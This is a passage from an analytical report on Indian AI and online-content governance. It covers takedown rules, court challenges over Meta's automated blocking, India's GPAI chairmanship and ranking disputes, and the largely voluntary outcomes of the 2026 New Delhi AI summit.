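Critics also worry about who can order takedowns. Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, contrasts rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules with the older blocking power in Section 69A of the IT Act. The Supreme Court upheld the Section 69A power in 2015 because it was limited to narrow grounds such as public order, required reasoned written orders, and gave affected speakers a chance to be heard. Rule 3(1)(d) lets central and state agencies demand removal of anything they consider unlawful under any Indian statute. They send many of these demands through Sahyog, a government portal. Agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses this way between March and July 2026, and 82% came from state authorities.

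MeitY had amended rule 3(1)(d) in October 2025, promising more "transparency, accountability and safeguards" in its announcement, *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021*. The rank requirement for police and the need for written reasons are real limits, but they give less protection to the person who posted the content, who has almost no chance of answering those reasons within three hours.

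On 30 March 2026 MeitY also proposed to extend its own powers. Under MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), platforms would have to obey the ministry's written advisories, guidelines and codes of practice to keep safe harbour. MeitY called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural". That description is hard to accept, because the draft would make following the ministry's advice a condition of legal protection. Each instruction would have to name its legal basis and be consistent with the IT Act. Critics quoted by ThePrint said that platforms might still have to follow an instruction that neither Parliament nor a court had examined.

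### The court cases and Meta's figures

The comedian Kunal Kamra has challenged the Sahyog portal and the rule on content blocking in the Bombay High Court. In July 2026, the court gave the government until 29 July to respond (Benwal, *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*, 2026). In August, X asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction requiring the company to join the portal (LiveLaw, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026).

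The newest cases concern rule 4(4), which used to require large platforms only to "endeavour" to detect certain content automatically but since February has required them to detect it. This includes anything "exactly identical" to material they have already removed under rule 3(1)(d), so one order now covers every identical copy.

Sinha reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of identical copies, not to more government orders. The Sahyog numbers fit that explanation, since the 298,000 addresses would account for only a small part of the total even if all of them had been on Meta's services. But automated detection also means that one mistaken order can now take down many posts. Meta's total covers every kind of local-law restriction, so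 it doesn't show how many of the items were deepfakes or how many removals were wrong.

On 19 November the Delhi High Court asked the other side to respond to a petition by the legal news site LiveLaw (2026). Instagram had restricted two of the site's reels about Supreme Court proceedings. Six days later Manu Jain, an official in the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, asked the same court to strike down the automatic-blocking duty. His petition lists birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes that Meta had blocked in India, all with the name or photograph of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case to 18 January 2027.

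These are one party's allegations, and Meta says it is still refining the system. One innocent explanation would be that the software blocks every post containing a photograph from a removed post, whatever the caption. That would still be a serious fault, because a birthday greeting that shares a picture with an unlawful post is not identical to it.

Vaishnaw gave his fullest public defence of the rules at the February briefing, before any of these figures existed. ANI's *What is illegal offline is illegal online* (2026) sums up his principle in its title. He also said he had "not found anyone who has opposed it", apparently meaning the labelling norms he had discussed with other countries. Few of the critics would dispute the principle, but they object to who applies it, because an official can now have a post removed in three hours without a judge having found it illegal, and software can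 then remove the copies without anyone looking at them.

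## What role does he claim for India in global AI governance?

Vaishnaw describes India as one of the world's leading AI countries and a model for others writing rules. He has some grounds for both claims. India has chaired an international body on AI, and in February 2026 it hosted a summit whose declaration both the United States and China endorsed. But the declaration is not binding and does not contain the word "safety". In his reported remarks, Vaishnaw also did not name the countries he said wanted to follow India's example.

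### Chairing the Global Partnership on AI

In his written reply to the Lok Sabha on 11 December 2024, Vaishnaw said that India, a founding member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), had "contributed significantly" to its vision of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. GPAI is a group of governments that supports research and practical projects on AI but does not make binding rules. It had 29 member countries, according to Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*.

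As evidence, MeitY listed India's GPAI posts as incoming chair for 2023, lead chair for 2024 and outgoing chair for 2025. These look like three stages of a single turn as chair, which Japan had before India and Serbia had after it. India also hosted two GPAI summits, with more than 22,000 participants in December 2023 and more than 12,000 in July 2024.

The main decision of India's year came on 3 July 2024, at a ministerial council in New Delhi that Jitin Prasada, Vaishnaw's junior minister, chaired. The members agreed to form a partnership with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. GPAI (2024) put the partnership at 44 countries, and Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (2024) records that all of them would take part on an equal footing. That was a gain for India, which is not an OECD member. But because it is based on the OECD's existing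 recommendation on AI, India had more influence on who takes part than on the partnership's principles.

Most of the other items in the reply are international texts that India signed or co-sponsored, such as the UN's Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The G20 declaration that leaders adopted in New Delhi in 2023 is better evidence of India's influence. It commits members to a "pro-innovation" approach to regulating AI, which is close to what Vaishnaw later said about India's policy.

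Vaishnaw made a bigger claim in February 2025, after Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris. He wrote on LinkedIn that India had played "a pivotal role" in shaping the leaders' statement, and called Modi the voice of the Global South (quoted in Daily Excelsior's *India played pivotal role in shaping Paris AI summit leaders’ statement*). A co-chair probably does influence the text, but the themes he listed, such as access to AI infrastructure and responsible use, are too general to trace to one government.

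### First tier or second?

At Davos in January 2026, Vaishnaw disagreed with Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), about India's rank in AI. The IMF's index covers infrastructure, skills, how widely an economy uses AI, and regulation and ethics. Storyboard18's *India clearly among global AI leaders* (2026) reports that Georgieva named the United States, Denmark and Singapore as the top three and put India among the stronger emerging markets.

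Vaishnaw rejected the IMF's description of India as a "second-tier" AI country and said it was "clearly in the first" tier. Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung* (2026) quotes him as saying that Stanford University ranks India third in the world in AI penetration, preparedness and talent. Outlook Business' *IT Minister Vaishnaw Rebuttles IMF’s ‘Second-Tier’ AI Country Remark on India* gives the rankings as third in preparedness and second in talent. In his December 2024 reply, he had cited a Stanford ranking of AI "vibrancy", based on 42 indicators, that put India in the top four with the United States, China and Britain.

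The two rankings seem to measure different things. Small countries like Denmark and Singapore can't lead an index that mainly rewards size, and Georgieva said China's scale had affected its position. A vibrancy ranking looks more like a measure of total AI activity, which helps a country with 1.4 billion people. Some of Vaishnaw's other Stanford figures measure growth, which can be high even in a country that still has a lot of catching up to do. In December 2025 he told the Rajya Sabha that India's annual AI hiring rate was about 33% and that its concentration of AI talent had more than tripled since 2016, according to Lokmat Times' *India leading the world in AI talent acquisition* (2025).

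Vaishnaw had a reasonable basis for calling India a leading AI country, but Stanford's ranking doesn't show that the IMF was wrong. Georgieva later called India's prospects in AI "remarkable", according to IANS's *India emerges as major AI force backed by reforms, digital infra* (2026). Neither ranking measures whether other governments follow India's lead on AI rules.

### Cheap computing instead of the largest models

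Vaishnaw also argued at Davos that a country doesn't need the largest models to have influence. He said models with 20 to 50 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) could handle nearly 95% of uses, and that the economic returns would come from deploying AI at the lowest cost. He expected India to become the biggest supplier of AI-driven services. In November 2026 he still said India wanted to be the "application capital of the world", according to webindia123's *India focused on becoming AI application capital of the world* (2026).

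Vaishnaw's argument also relies on public computing. India has signed up private suppliers to provide about 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, as a shared national facility. The original target was 10,000 or more. The government subsidises access for students, researchers and start-ups, who by Vaishnaw's account pay roughly a third of the global price. Taxpayers cover part of the cost, so the low price does not show that India has found a cheaper way to run the chips.

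This matters for governance because countries that can't run or adapt models have to accept the terms of those that can. With cheap processors, an Indian university can test or retrain an openly available model without a foreign company's permission. EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet, interpreted the summit's emphasis on computing as a roadmap for developing countries to build their own technology.

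Prokerala's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) reports that in October 2026 India took its shared-computing model into a ten-country pilot with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The participants also discussed a "sandbox" for checking fairness, robustness and safety before wider use. The pilot is modest evidence of India's influence abroad, but it is better evidence than a ranking because other governments are working with India on a specific programme.

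The argument is weaker on safety. Even if the 95% figure is right, the remaining 5% may include the uses that worry governments most, such as finding flaws in critical software. Small models also don't remove India's dependence on large foreign ones. *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after restrictions affecting the American developer Anthropic, the Indian government said the United States had promised that India's access to AI would continue. Needing such a promise leaves India with less leverage than the United States.

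Vaishnaw also said at Davos that India was pursuing its own AI strategy and would not align fully with the United States or China. A month later India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to secure chip supplies and counter Chinese AI. Joining makes his claim of independence somewhat harder to defend, though India can still differ with Washington on some questions.

### Which countries want rules like India's?

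On 16 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, Vaishnaw said that deepfakes needed global technical and legal solutions and that India was discussing them with ministers from more than 30 countries. Republic World's *In Talks With Over 30 Countries On Technical And Legal Solutions* (2026) names none of the countries. Four days later, he said three countries had "explicitly said" they would like a framework like India's. ANI's account of that briefing doesn't name them either.

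He was answering a question about deepfakes and other synthetic content, so he probably meant the new labelling rules and the techno-legal approach behind them. The three countries could have liked the text of the rules, but the rules were too new to have produced results. It is also unclear how much of the text they liked, since a country might copy India's labelling requirement but reject its three-hour takedown deadline.

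Vaishnaw predicted that labels and watermarks would become a global template within a few years. Modi had similarly called for global standards and authenticity labels on digital content on 19 February. Yet the summit's declaration doesn't mention deepfakes, labels or watermarks. If more than 30 governments had been close to agreement on deepfakes, one would expect at least a sentence about it. The talks may still lead to something, but a named country with a published draft would be much stronger evidence than anything Vaishnaw offered in February.

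### The New Delhi Declaration

India did get very broad support for the declaration itself, a diplomatic success for a host that wants to speak for the Global South. Vaishnaw announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). The official text of the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reports that the total later reached 91. The signatories include the United States, China, Russia and Britain, and many developing countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Ethiopia.

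The declaration's commitments are much weaker. Under "Secure and Trusted AI", the governments recognise "the importance of security in AI systems", as well as industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks". They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can adapt. The commons is the part closest to Vaishnaw's techno-legal approach, and it could be useful to a country with few AI researchers. But it is voluntary, like the declaration's other initiatives, and no government has to test a model, report an accident or restrict a dangerous system.

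The GPAI ministers had been more direct in July 2024. They acknowledged risks from AI, "particularly advanced AI systems", including risks to safety and security and possible malicious use. One likely reason for the difference is the number of governments involved, since a text that the US, China and Russia can all endorse has to leave out a lot. A lack of interest from India can't fully explain it, because India presided over both texts.

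Prasada told the Lok Sabha on 3 December 2025 that the summit would produce recommendations "rather than framing immediate binding regulations", according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Because India had not promised a binding outcome, faulting the summit for not producing a treaty would be unfair, but a non-binding text could still have named the risks.

### Did the summit advance safety?

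The Indian government announced separate promises by AI companies, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two voluntary pledges, to publish anonymised data on how people use the companies' systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. The language testing has some value for safety, but neither pledge requires a company to test whether its model can help with a cyberattack or escape human control.

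Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, told Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, was more critical. He said participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) likewise found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

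Brakel's criticism is hard to answer from the texts. Russell praised the pledges more as a possible first step than for their content, so whether his view proves right depends mostly on what happens next.

Some policymakers told Nolan that the summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. They saw it as a continuation of the Paris summit, where the emphasis had already begun to move from governance to commerce. Vaishnaw encouraged people to judge the event partly by its investment, saying he expected more than $200 billion for AI and deep tech in India over two years. The two largest Indian pledges, from Reliance and Adani, add up to $210 billion, but Reliance's runs for seven years and Adani's until 2035. If both companies spent evenly, they would supply only a little over $50 billion in the first two years, and the rest would have to come from faster spending or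 other investors.

### A smaller group of countries

In the 23 October 2026 appearance where he said AI's risks called for a law, Vaishnaw also urged the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. He said human oversight should extend across AI systems and their uses. EconoTimes does not report whether he counted India among those countries. India would qualify under the Stanford rankings he likes to cite, but not under the list Georgieva gave at Davos.

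A small group makes sense for this task because the countries that build the most capable models have the best access to them, and four governments can settle technical details more easily than 90. But it would exclude most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which is hard to reconcile with India's claim to speak for the Global South.

American cooperation would be essential and may be hard to get. At the February summit Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, rejected centralised oversight of AI and encouraged other countries to build on American technology. Washington might still accept shared evaluation principles, because each country could test its own models and compare results without a central authority. The governments would have to agree which dangerous abilities to test for, whether to test before release, and who sees the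 results. India could usefully design tests in Indian languages, where it has expertise that American and Chinese developers are likely to lack.
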